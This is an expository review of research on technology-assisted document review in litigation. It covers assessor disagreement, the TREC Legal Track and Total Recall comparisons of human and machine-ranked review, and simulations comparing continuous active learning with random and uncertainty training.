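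Webber, Chandar and Carterette write that nobody knows how much disagreement between assessors comes from inattention, how much from different ideas of what is relevant, and how much from different thresholds for judging a document relevant. In Voorhees's data, they found a link between agreement and search rankings. If the first assessor had accepted a document, a second assessor almost always accepted it too when the search systems ranked it high, but was as likely as not to reject it when they ranked it low.

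Purely random lapses would affect all documents equally, so the content plays a part. Chandar, Webber and Carterette (2013), in *Document Features Predicting Assessor Disagreement*, also found more disagreement about documents that covered many subjects. But neither result proves that the assessors held different opinions, because a tired reader is more likely to miss a passing mention than an obvious one.

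Comparing assessors with themselves gives better evidence of whether momentary lapses cause most disagreement. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) looked for near-identical documents that the same TREC assessor had judged for the same topic. When assessors had judged at least one copy relevant, they had judged the other not relevant 15% to 19% of the time. Their overlap with themselves was therefore 81% to 85%, compared with 42% to 49% between different assessors in Voorhees's study. If lapses caused most disagreement, these two ranges should be about the same, so the gap suggests that most disagreement has another cause.

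The comparison is rough, since the document collections differ and an assessor may remember the first copy, but a gap this large suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between reviewers, such as how they interpret the topic or how much evidence they need before marking a document relevant. Roitblat and colleagues quote the experts in the 2008 Legal Track, who said that lawyers set that threshold differently for different opponents and at different times in the same case.

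The dispute is also partly about what counts as an error. Webber (2012) points out in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* that the senior lawyer's reading is authoritative in a lawsuit, so a first-pass reviewer who disagrees with it is wrong. By that definition, Grossman and Cormack could be right that most inconsistency is error, even if the errors come from sincere and lasting differences in how people read the request. The cause still matters to anyone managing a review, because rest and double-checking can reduce lapses but won't help a reviewer who has misunderstood what the senior lawyer wants.

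### What changes a reviewer's judgement

Webber, Bryan Toth and Marjorie Desamito tested whether more detailed instructions would reduce misunderstanding, using the request about document destruction. Two high-school students labelled one batch of emails and attachments working from only the one-sentence request, and another batch working from the expert's five pages of criteria and examples. Each batch had about 234 documents, of which half were responsive and most had been the subject of earlier appeals.

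Webber measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The students' agreement with each other was 0.52 with the short request and 0.53 with the detailed guidelines. One student's agreement with the expert-corrected labels rose from 0.45 to 0.56, while the other's fell from 0.71 to 0.64. None of these changes was statistically significant. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a change of about 0.23, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It also covered only one request and two students.

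The students then re-read some of the documents together and agreed almost completely, with kappas of 0.99 and 0.95. Their agreement with the official labels was then 0.67 to 0.69. The weaker student improved but the stronger one hardly changed, and Webber suspects that one adopted the other's view. Two reviewers who have talked can agree with each other much better than with the expert.

Longer collaboration may improve agreement more. Webber also cites a 2002 study by Eero Sormunen in which six master's students relabelled 2,772 TREC documents over six months, with a trial round, corrections and regular meetings. Agreement reached an F1 of 83%, or an overlap of about 71%, but few litigation teams have six months to review so few documents.

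Webber's students also agreed with the expert more closely than TREC's official reviewers did. Those reviewers were legally trained professionals, and their kappa was 0.32. They had labelled a different mix of documents, which affects kappa, so this doesn't prove that the students were better. Wang (2011) tested the value of legal training more directly in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users' Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*. Four law students and four library science students each labelled 100 documents for each of four Legal Track requests, using the same guidelines. Half of the documents were responsive.

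Both groups found 65% of the responsive documents. The law students correctly rejected 88% of the others and the library science students 82%, so overall accuracy was about 77% and 73%. The library science students therefore wrongly accepted 18% of the non-responsive documents, against 12% for the law students. That difference is small in this sample, but it would add many unnecessary documents in a collection where few are responsive. Individuals varied far more than the groups did. Recall on a single request ranged from 26% to 88%, and speed from 13 to 83 documents an hour, with no reliable link between speed and accuracy. Wang's study had only four people in each group, so it can't rule out a benefit from legal training, but it gives little support to the idea that a law degree makes someone a dependable reviewer.

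The order of the documents matters too. In three of the five TREC collections that Scholer and colleagues examined, assessors were significantly more likely to contradict themselves when more documents separated the two copies of a document. In one collection, the copies were an average of 133 documents apart when their labels differed and 32 apart when they matched. Assessors seemed to be more consistent when they saw similar documents in between, perhaps because these reminded them of their earlier decision. They also showed what the researchers call inertia, a tendency to give a document the same label as the one just before it. This held even for duplicates, which should have received the same label regardless of what came before.

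Some of this inconsistency is avoidable. On one set of topics, assessors who reviewed documents in file-number order contradicted themselves on 16% of the duplicate pairs. Those who ran searches and judged the ranked results did so on 8%, probably because ranked lists put similar documents close together.

Ranked lists have a drawback, however, because reviewers seem to become stricter when more of the documents they see are responsive. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) showed participants the same documents mixed into different sets. Participants who saw them among documents chosen at random or because the software was unsure about them labelled the shared documents responsive 54% of the time. The figure was 42% for participants who saw them among documents the software had ranked as most likely to be responsive.

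Real reviews create the same two settings as this laboratory study. In continuous active learning, reviewers mostly read top-ranked documents, and later they check a random sample of the unreviewed set, in which almost nothing is responsive. If reviewers are more willing to call documents responsive during the check, they will count some documents as missed that they would have rejected during the review, and the recall estimate will be too low.

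## Direct comparisons of human and machine-ranked review

A fair comparison of people and software requires the same request, the same documents, and a reference standard that neither side supplied. The Verizon study met only the first two conditions. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack came closer by using data from TREC's 2009 Legal Track, which had been designed to compare search teams with one another. They compared the two best teams with the people who had labelled the test documents, and concluded that TAR can be more accurate than manually reviewing every document, with a small fraction of the effort. Critics have examined the article closely because American judges cited it when they first approved TAR.

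### How the 2009 exercise worked

*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a mock securities fraud suit with seven requests for production. The collection held 836,165 real emails and attachments from the mailboxes of about 150 Enron employees, though the organisers' own count is slightly higher, at 847,791. One request asked for anything about destroying or keeping documents, and another for anything about fantasy football and gambling on the sport. Eleven teams took part, eight of them from companies. Each team took on one to four requests and, as in 2008, could normally spend up to ten hours with each request's topic authority. It then had to label the entire collection.

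To score the teams, the organisers also had to look for responsive documents among the hundreds of thousands that no team had selected. For each request, they grouped the messages by which teams had picked them. With four teams, there were 16 groups, from messages that all four picked to messages that none did. They drew a random sample from each group, taking a much larger share of the messages that at least one team had picked. The samples averaged about 7,000 documents per request. Volunteers, mostly law students, labelled the samples for four requests, and lawyers at two document-review firms labelled the other three.

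The teams then appealed first-pass labels to the topic authority, giving written reasons, and labels that nobody appealed became final. The organisers extrapolated from the final labels to estimate each team's recall and precision.

Every sampled document therefore had a first-pass label and a final one. Grossman and Cormack treated the first-pass labels as a manual review and scored them against the final labels, just as TREC had scored the teams. Nobody had read the whole collection, so the manual review scores are estimates of what the same reviewers would have achieved if they had read all of it.

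### How Waterloo and H5 worked

The University of Waterloo team, to which Cormack belonged, took on four requests. Its members first ran searches and labelled about 12,500 of the resulting documents, at 22 seconds each, using a screen that showed excerpts and required one click per document. These labels trained ranking software that Cormack and Mojdeh (2009), in *Machine Learning for Information Retrieval*, had adapted from spam filtering. The software treated each document as a string of bytes, without separating it into words.

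The team then read the highest-ranked documents that it had not yet labelled, as plain text, pressing one key for each. It labelled about 50,000 in this phase, at three seconds each, and sometimes went back to searching when new information came up. Finally, it estimated how quickly responsive documents became less common further down the ranking and chose the cutoff that would maximise F1, the goal TREC had set. All this took 118 hours, or about 30 hours per request. At 50 documents an hour, reading the whole collection once would take nearly 17,000 hours.

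H5, the legal search company that had done well in 2008, took only the request about document destruction. It didn't use machine ranking, so only the four Waterloo efforts are a test of machine-ranked review. H5's staff used more than half of their ten hours with the topic authority to work out in detail what counted as responsive. They then wrote many narrow queries, each meant to catch a few documents that were nearly all responsive, and tested and revised the queries on samples. H5 read 20,000 documents over seven or eight weeks but declined to say how many hours that took.

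People also did much of the work in those four efforts. The Waterloo team submitted only documents that a team member had read, so its results are for filtered TAR and don't show how accurate the software's labels would have been without that check.

### Results by request

| Request | Review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepay transactions (a type of commodity deal) | Waterloo | 77.8% | 91.2% | 84.0% |
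| | Law students | 75.6% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Deals under accounting standard FAS 140 | Waterloo | 67.3% | 88.4% | 76.4% |
| | Law students | 79.9% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 69.2% | 76.9% |
| | Review firms | 25.2% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Document destruction | H5 | 76.2% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| | Review firms | 36.9% | 25.5% | 30.2% |
| Football | Waterloo | 76.1% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
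| | Review firms | 79.0% | 89.0% | 83.7% |
| Average | TAR | 76.7% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| | First-pass reviewers | 59.3% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The TAR teams read an average of 15,521 documents per request, or 1.9% of the collection. Their average precision and F1 were far higher than the first-pass reviewers', and these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). Their average recall was 17 percentage points higher, but not significantly so in statistical terms. The recall estimates are rough. For example, the organisers' 95% confidence interval for Waterloo's 77.8% recall on prepay transactions runs from 48% to 100%.

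TAR's recall advantage comes entirely from two requests, on forecasts and document destruction, where the review firms' lawyers found 25% and 37% of the responsive documents. On the other three requests, recall was about the same for both methods. Grossman and Cormack therefore claim only that TAR can match manual review on recall and beat it on precision, with much less reading.

On the football request, the review firms' lawyers did as well as Waterloo on every measure. Football was the only subject the organisers assumed most participants already knew. The entries also overlapped with the first-pass labels far more than on most other requests, with overlap above 70% for three of the four teams. A reviewer can recognise an email about a football game without training, but needs to know some accounting to spot an FAS 140 deal. The result suggests that people can review a large sample accurately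 when the request is easy to understand, though one request is weak evidence for a general rule.

### The responsive documents that reviewers missed

Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 documents that lawyers at the review firms had rejected in the first-pass review but that both the TAR team and the topic authority had accepted. Of these, 160 concerned document destruction and 51 concerned football.

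They classed 137 of the 211 (65%) as plain errors, including an email whose sender promised to be free after shredding until 11am and another in which a man asked a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. They attributed another 67, just under a third, to misreading the guidelines. One of these was an automatic warning that a mailbox was nearly full, which was responsive because the topic authority had decided that advice to delete old messages fell within the request. They considered only seven arguable, including a joke about watching "manly" Monday night football.

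Choosing documents this way favours clear cases, as it did in the authors' later study of appeals. Grossman was also the topic authority for document destruction, so for 160 of the 211 documents she was helping to judge whether her own final labels were open to doubt. The reported share of arguable cases is therefore probably too low. The shredding email is still hard to dismiss as arguable, since no sensible reading of the request would exclude it.

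### Why the reviewers' precision was so low

A fairly small error rate is enough to produce the law students' 5% precision on prepay transactions. The organisers estimated that 1,524 of the 569,034 messages were responsive. With 75.6% recall, the students would have found about 1,150 of them. For precision to be 5%, they must also have accepted about 21,900 of the non-responsive messages, or less than 4%.

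That estimate is also based on few labels. Each sampled message that no team had selected represented about 290 messages in the collection, while each of the other sampled messages represented about eight. About 75 mistaken labels on messages that no team had selected would be enough to account for all 21,900 false alarms.

In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) object that lawyers nearly always filter a collection before reviewing it, so the fair comparison would be between TAR and manual review of a filtered set. They are a litigator, a company lawyer and two consultants who use TAR in most of their own cases.

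Filtering the collection first could have made a large difference. If the students had reviewed a set with ten non-responsive messages for every responsive one, and made errors at the same rates, their precision would have been about 66%. In practice it would probably have been lower, because irrelevant messages that match a search term are harder to reject than random ones. The filter would also have lowered recall somewhat. But most of the 86-point gap in precision on this request depends on the assumption that people read an unfiltered collection. That assumption doesn't explain the poor recall on forecasts and document destruction.

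### The best two teams of eleven

Grossman and Cormack chose Waterloo and H5 because they thought these teams were the most likely to show that TAR can beat manual review, and they knew beforehand that each had the best scores on its requests. To allow for this, they multiplied their P values by 11, the number of teams, and the differences remained highly significant. This corrects for the possibility that the two teams were merely lucky, but it doesn't show how a typical team would have done.

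Keeling and colleagues calculate from the organisers' scores that the 24 sets of labels submitted by eleven teams averaged 41.4% recall and 51.3% precision. The first-pass reviewers had better recall, at 59.3%. The teams' average includes two requests that Grossman and Cormack left out, and the organisers considered the scores for one of those unreliable. On the five requests that Grossman and Cormack used, the 12 entries from teams other than Waterloo and H5 averaged about 38% recall and 44% precision.

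Some of those low scores have special causes. One company searched only certain employees' mailboxes to test the effect of doing so, and its recall was 3%. Three of the 12 entries came from teams that appealed nothing, so errors in the first-pass labels may have counted against them. Even so, a law firm that hired one of these teams at random in 2009 would have had little reason to expect Waterloo's results. The official summary of the track's later years, quoted by the software company CloudNine, says that "several participants" achieved recall about as high as anyone could reasonably measure, and that there was still plenty of room for improvement.

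### Appeals that only one side could make

Waterloo and H5 disagreed with the first-pass reviewers on 2,146 sampled documents across the five requests. They appealed the reviewers' labels on 1,726 of these documents and won 1,536 of the appeals (89%). The first-pass reviewers had no chance to respond to the appeals. The topic authorities knew that every appeal came from a competing team, and they had already discussed the request with some of those teams.

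This could have favoured the teams, especially on messages that no team had selected. Each ruling on such a message carried so much weight that even a slight bias in the topic authority's decisions could noticeably lower the reviewers' precision and raise the teams' recall.

Grossman and Cormack reply that the procedure also had the opposite effect. If a team overlooked a reviewer's mistake or chose not to appeal it, it became part of the reference standard, so the reviewer got credit for it and the team lost points. If both sides made the same mistake, nobody appealed and both scores came out too high. They add that the reviewers had more detailed guidelines than the teams. For the FAS 140 request, for example, the guidelines named the deals and companies involved, which the teams had to find out for themselves.

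For four requests, the appeals raised the best team's estimated recall from under 20% to about 80%. Critics took this as a sign of bias. Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (2017), argue that ordinary error explains it. If even a tiny share of the more than 700,000 non-responsive documents were wrongly marked responsive, estimated recall would be too low until the appeals corrected most of those errors.

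The arithmetic supports them, so the scores before the appeals can't be taken as the true ones. But it doesn't rule out some bias in the rulings. To check for that, a second lawyer would have to decide the appealed documents again without knowing who had appealed, and nobody seems to have done this for the whole set.

### How good the reviewers were

William Webber's *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review* (2011), as summarised by Keeling and colleagues, examined the comparison at the level of individual reviewers. Reviewers working on the same request accepted very different shares of their documents as relevant, which Webber thought pointed to a lack of the supervision that a professional review would have. He then hypothetically reassigned the work of reviewers whose share differed significantly from the median to more reliable reviewers. The manual scores generally improved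 for every request but one, and he suggested that the reviewers on that request had been properly supervised from the start.

The organisers had already found one extreme case, in which a volunteer on the prepay request accepted 64% of a batch of 501 documents, compared with an average of 9% for the other batches. Many of the accepted documents had nothing to do with prepay transactions but might have been relevant to another request, such as the one about football. The volunteer had apparently reviewed the batch for all seven requests at once, and the organisers discarded the batch. In a real review, a manager who compared reviewers' acceptance rates would notice such an outlier within a day or so.

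Webber's adjustment shows that ordinary quality control could have improved the manual results. But it removes reviewers for being unusual, and the median reviewer isn't necessarily right. Webber also found that the law students' precision on prepay transactions rose from 5% to 41% when he scored only the sampled documents, without extrapolating to the whole collection.

Keeling and colleagues put much of the blame on the law students, who they believed could not match experienced lawyers. The results don't fit this explanation well. The students found 76% and 80% of the responsive documents on their two requests, while the review firms' lawyers found 25% and 37% on two of their own requests. Keeling and colleagues also cite the 211 missed documents as evidence of the students' poor work, but lawyers at the review firms had missed those documents.

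The two groups may have differed more in strictness than in skill. The published scores imply that the students wrongly accepted between 1.5% and 4% of non-responsive messages, while the firms' lawyers wrongly accepted well under 1%. Stricter reviewers usually miss more responsive messages. However, the groups worked on different requests, so the subject matter could also explain the difference.

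A more persuasive objection is that the study compared motivated experts with people who had little at stake. The Waterloo team included a computer scientist who had designed the software, while each student labelled one or two batches for a mock lawsuit. Waterloo's higher precision may be partly because its members read documents more carefully, or because the ranking put similar documents together, which made them easier to read. The data aren't enough to separate these effects from the software's contribution.

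Keeling and colleagues describe their own experiment, from a case with more than ten million documents. Their model selected documents with an estimated 75% recall and 80.7% precision, and lawyers then read the selection to remove the non-responsive ones. In a sample of 1,602, the lawyers accepted 1,384 and rejected 218. Experts re-read the rejected documents and agreed that 161 were non-responsive, but judged the other 57 responsive. According to the article, the lawyers' review raised precision to 96.4%.

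The published counts don't support that figure. The 57 wrongly rejected documents are 3.6% of the sample, and subtracting this from 100% gives 96.4%. But precision depends on how many of the 1,384 accepted documents were responsive, and the article gives no expert labels for those. If the model's estimated precision was right, about 309 of the 1,602 documents were not responsive. The lawyers removed 161 of these, which would raise precision to about 89%. Their mistakes would also have lowered recall by about three points. Human checking still improved precision, but by about half as much as the article reports.

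### One archivist and 401,960 emails

The 2009 data did not show whether better reviewers would have beaten the software. In a reply to Webber's critique, the software company OrcaTec (2012) said that inconsistent reviewers also worsen a machine's results, since even a very accurate system will do poorly if the people training it apply different standards. OrcaTec recommended that the person who knows the case best both train the system and check its output.

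Cormack and Grossman's 2017 study, subtitled *Roger and Me*, concerns a review by Roger Christman, the senior state records archivist of Virginia. He had read all 401,960 emails in a collection from Governor Tim Kaine's administration to decide which ones the public could see. This was his official job, so he had more reason to be careful than a volunteer would. He first picked out emails about the Virginia Tech shooting that the state had a legal duty to preserve. He then separated the remaining emails into archival records and other material, and finally decided which archival records to restrict.

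More than two years later, he re-read a sample of 2,798 emails without seeing his earlier labels. His two readings disagreed on 901 of them. About two months after the second reading, he read those 901 a third time, again without seeing his earlier labels. The reference standard uses the label from the first two readings where they agreed, and the label from the third where they didn't.

Cormack and Grossman then simulated his review as if he had used continuous active learning. They gave the software his original label for each email it selected, and stopped when new responsive emails turned up rarely enough to meet a stopping rule. The same rule set a cutoff in the ranking, and the software classified every email above it as responsive. Where the classification differed from his original label, they used his second reading to decide between the two.

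| Decision | Review | Recall | Precision | Emails read |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virginia Tech emails | Manual | 97% | 91% | 401,960 |
| | Machine-ranked | 96% | 96% | 40,522 |
| Archival records | Manual | 89% | 84% | 381,819 |
| | Machine-ranked | 90% | 89% | 332,410 |
| Restricted records | Manual | 98% | 75% | 146,594 |
| | Machine-ranked | 95% | 80% | 38,048 |

On average, the machine-ranked review had 93% recall and 88% precision, compared with 95% and 83% for the manual review. Only the difference in precision was statistically significant. Christman's manual review was far better than that of the first-pass reviewers in 2009, and the machine-ranked review still performed about as well as his.

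Software saved 90% of the reading for the Virginia Tech emails but only 13% for archival records, which made up about 38% of that collection by Christman's classification. Software saves the most reading when responsive documents are rare, because reviewers who aim to confirm every responsive document have to read at least that many.

The comparison favours the machine-ranked review in one way, because only that review included a second reading wherever the software and the archivist disagreed. Some of the gain in precision may come from that second reading. A manual review could also include one if someone knew which emails to check, and much of what the software contributes in practice is picking out the labels most likely to be wrong.

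A companion experiment in the same article separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the second look. Cormack and Grossman simulated reviews of the news articles from Voorhees's study, using the second and third assessors in turn as the reader. The original assessor's labels served as the standard.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
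| Everything the software put forward | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| Documents the reader then accepted | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| The same, with a second assessor settling disputes | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The software showed the reader 94% of the responsive documents, but the reader accepted only 55%. Most of the missed documents were therefore ones the reader had seen and rejected. Some of those rejections reflect a different view of the topic, since the standard for responsiveness was another assessor's opinion. Using the second assessor raised recall by nine percentage points and required about 750 extra readings per topic.

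Poor labels also did little harm to the ranking. On one topic, the two assessors would have found 34% and 59% of the responsive documents if they had read everything, yet the software surfaced responsive documents at nearly the same rate whichever assessor trained it. Cormack and Grossman take this as evidence against the common warning of "garbage in, garbage out". However, both assessors were skilled professionals, and a reader who completely misunderstood the topic could harm the ranking more.

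Christman's three readings also show how consistent one expert can be. The overlap between his first and second readings was 81% for the Virginia Tech emails, 64% for restricted records and 60% for archival records. These overlaps are higher than most published figures for two different reviewers, but he still changed his mind about two in five of the emails he had called archival in either reading. He described the third reading as challenging, which suggests that many of the emails were hard to classify and that the differences weren't just keying errors.

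The software's labels overlapped with those from his second reading by 80%, 56% and 62% on the same three decisions. On two of them, this was about as high as the overlap between his own two readings. The software had been trained on his original labels, so it was partly reproducing his earlier judgement.

Both experiments were simulations. The archivist had labelled the emails in a different order from the one the software would have chosen, and Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that a ranked order might have changed some of his decisions.

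A more recent study, *Variations in Relevance Judgments*, applied the idea of scoring people as competing systems to web search. Two new assessors labeled the results for each topic in a 2019 TREC collection, and their scores could no longer be meaningfully separated from those of the best systems. When people and software score about the same against one person's labels, the test can't show which is better.

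## Simulated reviews that compare ranking methods

A live review can test only one ranking method, because reviewers who have already read a document can't judge it afresh under another. Simulations avoid this problem by reusing labels that people gave earlier, as Cormack and Grossman did with Christman's emails. The ranking software picks a document, the simulation looks up its stored label, and the software retrains as if a reviewer had just made the decision. No further human review is needed, so researchers can run many methods on the same collection and count how many documents each would have shown a reviewer before reaching a given recall.

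The stored labels stand in for the reviewer's decisions and serve as the reference standard for recall. Some simulations use a separate set of labels for each purpose. If the same set is used for both, the simulated reviewer never makes a mistake.

### From text to a score

In the best-known comparison, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman tested three ways of choosing the documents that train the software. They kept everything else the same, including how the software represented the text.

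Ranking software first turns each document into a list of features, which are often the words it contains. Cormack and Grossman used overlapping strings of four characters from the first 30,000 characters of each document. "Shredding" contains "shre", "hred" and "redd", among other strings, and shares those three with "shredder". The software recorded whether a string was present, not how often it appeared.

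A model then gives each feature a weight. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models, the software adds up the weights of the features in a document and converts the total into a probability that the document is responsive:

score = starting value + sum of the weights of the document's features

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

When a reviewer labels a document, the software compares the label (1 for responsive, 0 for not) with the probability it had calculated. It then corrects the starting value and the weight of every feature in that document:

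new weight = old weight + step size × (label − probability)

Cormack and Grossman's main runs used a support vector machine, which also adds up weights but corrects them by a different rule. They repeated most of the experiments with logistic regression and got similar results.

### One round by hand

Suppose a party requests documents about a train accident. The software has used a few earlier labels to give "accident" a weight of +2.0, "insurance" +0.3 and "lunch" −0.5. All other words have a weight of 0, and the starting value is −1.0. Four emails remain unread, and the table lists the words that matter in each.

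| Email | Words | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | accident, brake, situation | 1.00 | 73% | (read) | (read) |
| 2 | insurance | −0.70 | 33% | −0.43 | 39% |
| 3 | brake, situation | −1.00 | 27% | −0.19 | 45% |
| 4 | lunch | −1.50 | 18% | −1.23 | 23% |

Under continuous active learning (CAL), the reviewer reads Email 1 first, because it ranks highest, and labels it responsive. The software had calculated a 0.73 probability that it was responsive, so with a step size of 1 the correction is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. The software adds 0.27 to the starting value and to the weights of "accident", "brake" and "situation". Email 3 now ranks above Email 2, so the reviewer reads it next, even though it never mentions an accident. The searchers in the San Francisco case missed documents like this, whose writers used "unfortunate situation"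 instead of "accident".

A wrong label would also affect the ranking of other emails. If the reviewer had wrongly rejected Email 1, the correction would have been −0.73, and Email 3's probability would have fallen to 4%, putting it in last place. A single mistake does less damage in real software because the software refits the weights to all the labels collected so far, often thousands.

The other two training policies choose the first document differently. Uncertainty training picks the document whose probability is closest to 50%, here Email 2, because its label should help the model most in separating responsive from non-responsive documents. Random training picks any of the four documents with equal chance. Both policies belong to the older workflow, in which training ends before the main reading begins.

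### How much reading each policy needed

Cormack and Grossman ran the three policies on eight reviews. Four used requests from the 2009 TREC exercise and a collection of 723,537 documents. Those requests covered prepay transactions, FAS 140 deals, financial forecasts and football. The other four reviews came from real legal matters, with collections of 293,549 to 1,118,116 documents.

For the TREC requests, the simulated reviewer's decisions came from the Waterloo team's old labels, and TREC's final labels were the reference standard. For the legal matters, the decisions came from the first-pass reviewer's labels, and the reference standard was the set of documents the party eventually produced after a second review and quality checks.

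CAL and uncertainty training both began with 1,000 documents from the results of a keyword search. The searches were crude. For example, the one for football was just "football" or the name "eric bass", and it matched about half of the responsive documents. Each policy then added 1,000 documents per round. The table gives the number of documents, in thousands, that a person would have had to read to reach 75% recall.

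| Review | Richness | CAL | Uncertainty training | Random training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepay transactions | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| FAS 140 deals | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Legal matter A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Legal matter B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal matter C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Legal matter D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

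CAL required less reading than random training in all eight reviews, and random training required almost five times as much in total. These figures favor the other methods, because Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to choose the best training set size for each review.

Without hindsight, uncertainty training looks much riskier than the table suggests. On prepay transactions, a team that stopped training after 5,000 documents would have read 7,000 in all, but one that stopped after 2,000 would have read 237,000. On legal matter D, a team using any of the three fixed training sizes that Cormack and Grossman tried would have read 53,000 to 60,000 documents, compared with 18,000 at the best size. A real team has to guess when the model has stopped improving, usually from samples, and a wrong guess can greatly increase the number of documents it has to read.

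The stored labels may have helped CAL a little. The simulation counted any document the original reviewers had never seen as non-responsive, and the Waterloo team had found its documents with an early form of CAL. A rival method that found a responsive document Waterloo had missed would therefore have learned from a wrong label. But Waterloo's labels covered 84% to 90% of the responsive documents on those four requests, so this can hardly explain a ninefold difference on prepay transactions.

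### The case for random training

Many lawyers and software companies believed at the time that training documents had to be random. Tredennick and Noel recount in *Comparing Active Learning to Random Sampling* that Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks had argued this in a law journal. Schieneman and Gricks worried that documents a lawyer picks by hand may not be representative. If the lawyer's search terms reflect one idea of what is responsive, the software could learn that idea and rank everything else low. An opponent also has reason to distrust examples that the other side's lawyers chose.

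Cormack and Grossman replied that random samples can also miss whole types of responsive documents. In their example, a collection holds a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are responsive. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 1,000 emails, ten of them responsive, and about 100 spreadsheets, with about a 37% chance that none of the spreadsheets would be responsive. The software might then learn to treat spreadsheets as unimportant. A lawyer who suspects that spreadsheets are important can search for a responsive one and add it to the training set. Cormack and Grossman also found it hard to see how an early bias could last through a whole CAL review, because the software has to move on to less obvious documents once the easy ones run out. That is plausible, but the 2014 study didn't test it directly.

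William Webber, in a post archived by ComplexDiscovery, pointed out that the article mixed the question of how to choose the starting documents with that of how to choose later ones. The article's supplementary runs partly separate the two questions and show that the later choices matter more. When CAL began with random documents instead of keyword results, seven of the eight reviews needed at most 4,000 more documents. When random training began with keyword results, it still required more reading than CAL on every review.

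The choice of starting documents mattered in the eighth review, on financial forecasts, because only 0.25% of the collection was responsive and the 1,000 random starting documents included just two responsive ones. From that random start, CAL needed 637,000 documents, nearly the whole collection, to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 when it started from a keyword search.

Some supporters of random training replied that such collections are too sparse for TAR. Cormack and Grossman thought people had mistaken a weakness of random training for a weakness of TAR. They had no suitable collections with richness above 10%, where they expected CAL's lead to shrink but not disappear.

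Roitblat, who had led the Verizon study and by then worked for a software vendor, defended random sampling. In *After the eDiscovery Turkey*, he complained that Cormack and Grossman had answered with vitriol and ignored his main questions. In a *Guest Blog*, Cormack and Grossman accused unnamed critics of spreading disinformation.

Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes the e-Discovery Team blog, rejected random training, but in *Latest Grossman and Cormack Study Proves Folly of Using Random Search* (2014) he warned that reading only the top-ranked documents can make a search "myopic" and miss new types of responsive document. He preferred to mix top-ranked and uncertain documents with keyword searches and any other method that seemed useful. His team soon had a chance to test that approach against a fully automated one.

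### A baseline that nobody consistently beat

In 2015 and 2016, TREC ran a Total Recall Track in which a web server replaced the human reviewer. Each team's software or staff sent documents to the server one at a time, and the server immediately returned a label showing whether the document was responsive. Teams tried to find nearly all the responsive documents while sending as few others as possible.

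The organisers also gave every team a working CAL program, the Baseline Model Implementation, which doesn't need a lawyer to choose search terms. The program treats the short description of the topic as a responsive document and uses 100 random documents as temporary examples of non-responsive ones. It requests the label of the top-ranked document, retrains, and repeats with slightly larger batches each time.

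*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, by Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, reports that no entry in either year consistently found more responsive documents with less effort than this baseline. The main test in 2016 had 34 topics and 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Teams also had to declare when they would have stopped because more reading was no longer worth the effort. In the table, R is the number of responsive documents for a topic, so a perfect ranking would reach 100% recall after R documents.

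| Entry | Recall after R documents | Recall after R + 1,000 | Recall at declared stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline, automatic | 71% | 93% | 95% |
| SFSU, automatic | 71% | 94% | 97% |
| e-Discovery Team, with people | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| catres, with people | 51% | 79% | 74% |

The academic team SFSU did slightly better on these emails, but not on a collection of 2.1 million emails from two Illinois governors or on 800,000 tweets. Its program was also more than ten times slower than the baseline, taking over a week on the Illinois emails instead of several hours. The two commercial teams stopped much earlier, so their 74% partly reflects a different view of how much effort was reasonable. But stopping early doesn't explain the whole difference, because their recall was also lower after the same number of documents.

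Losey's team had another advantage because it read an average of more than 100 documents per topic on its own and didn't submit all of them to the server, even though the rules required it. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, gave the other entries an equal head start. The baseline's recall then rose to 79%, compared with 67% for Losey's team and 61% for catres.

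The organisers had a stake in this result, since Cormack and Grossman had developed CAL. They had also used similar software to help choose which documents assessors would label, and counted every unlabelled document as non-responsive. The catres team suspected that it had lost credit for responsive documents nobody had checked. Only 59% of its top documents had labels, compared with 88% for the baseline.

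To test this, Cormack read a sample of the catres team's top documents without knowing which ones had labels. He judged 79% of the labelled documents responsive but only 10% of the unlabelled ones. Three other assessors had also labelled a separate sample of 50 documents per topic. Based on their majority vote, Losey's team had 67% recall after R documents and the baseline had 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim that the baseline clearly won therefore depends on adjusting for the extra reading. But the results provide no evidence that skilled searchers with software do reliably better than the software alone, which surprised the organisers.

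The track also tested Losey's warning about missing whole types of document. Assessors sorted the responsive emails into 348 folders, about ten per topic, by the aspect of the topic they covered. The baseline's average recall across folders was 95% at its declared stop, the same as its overall recall. Its recall for emails the assessors considered important was 96%.

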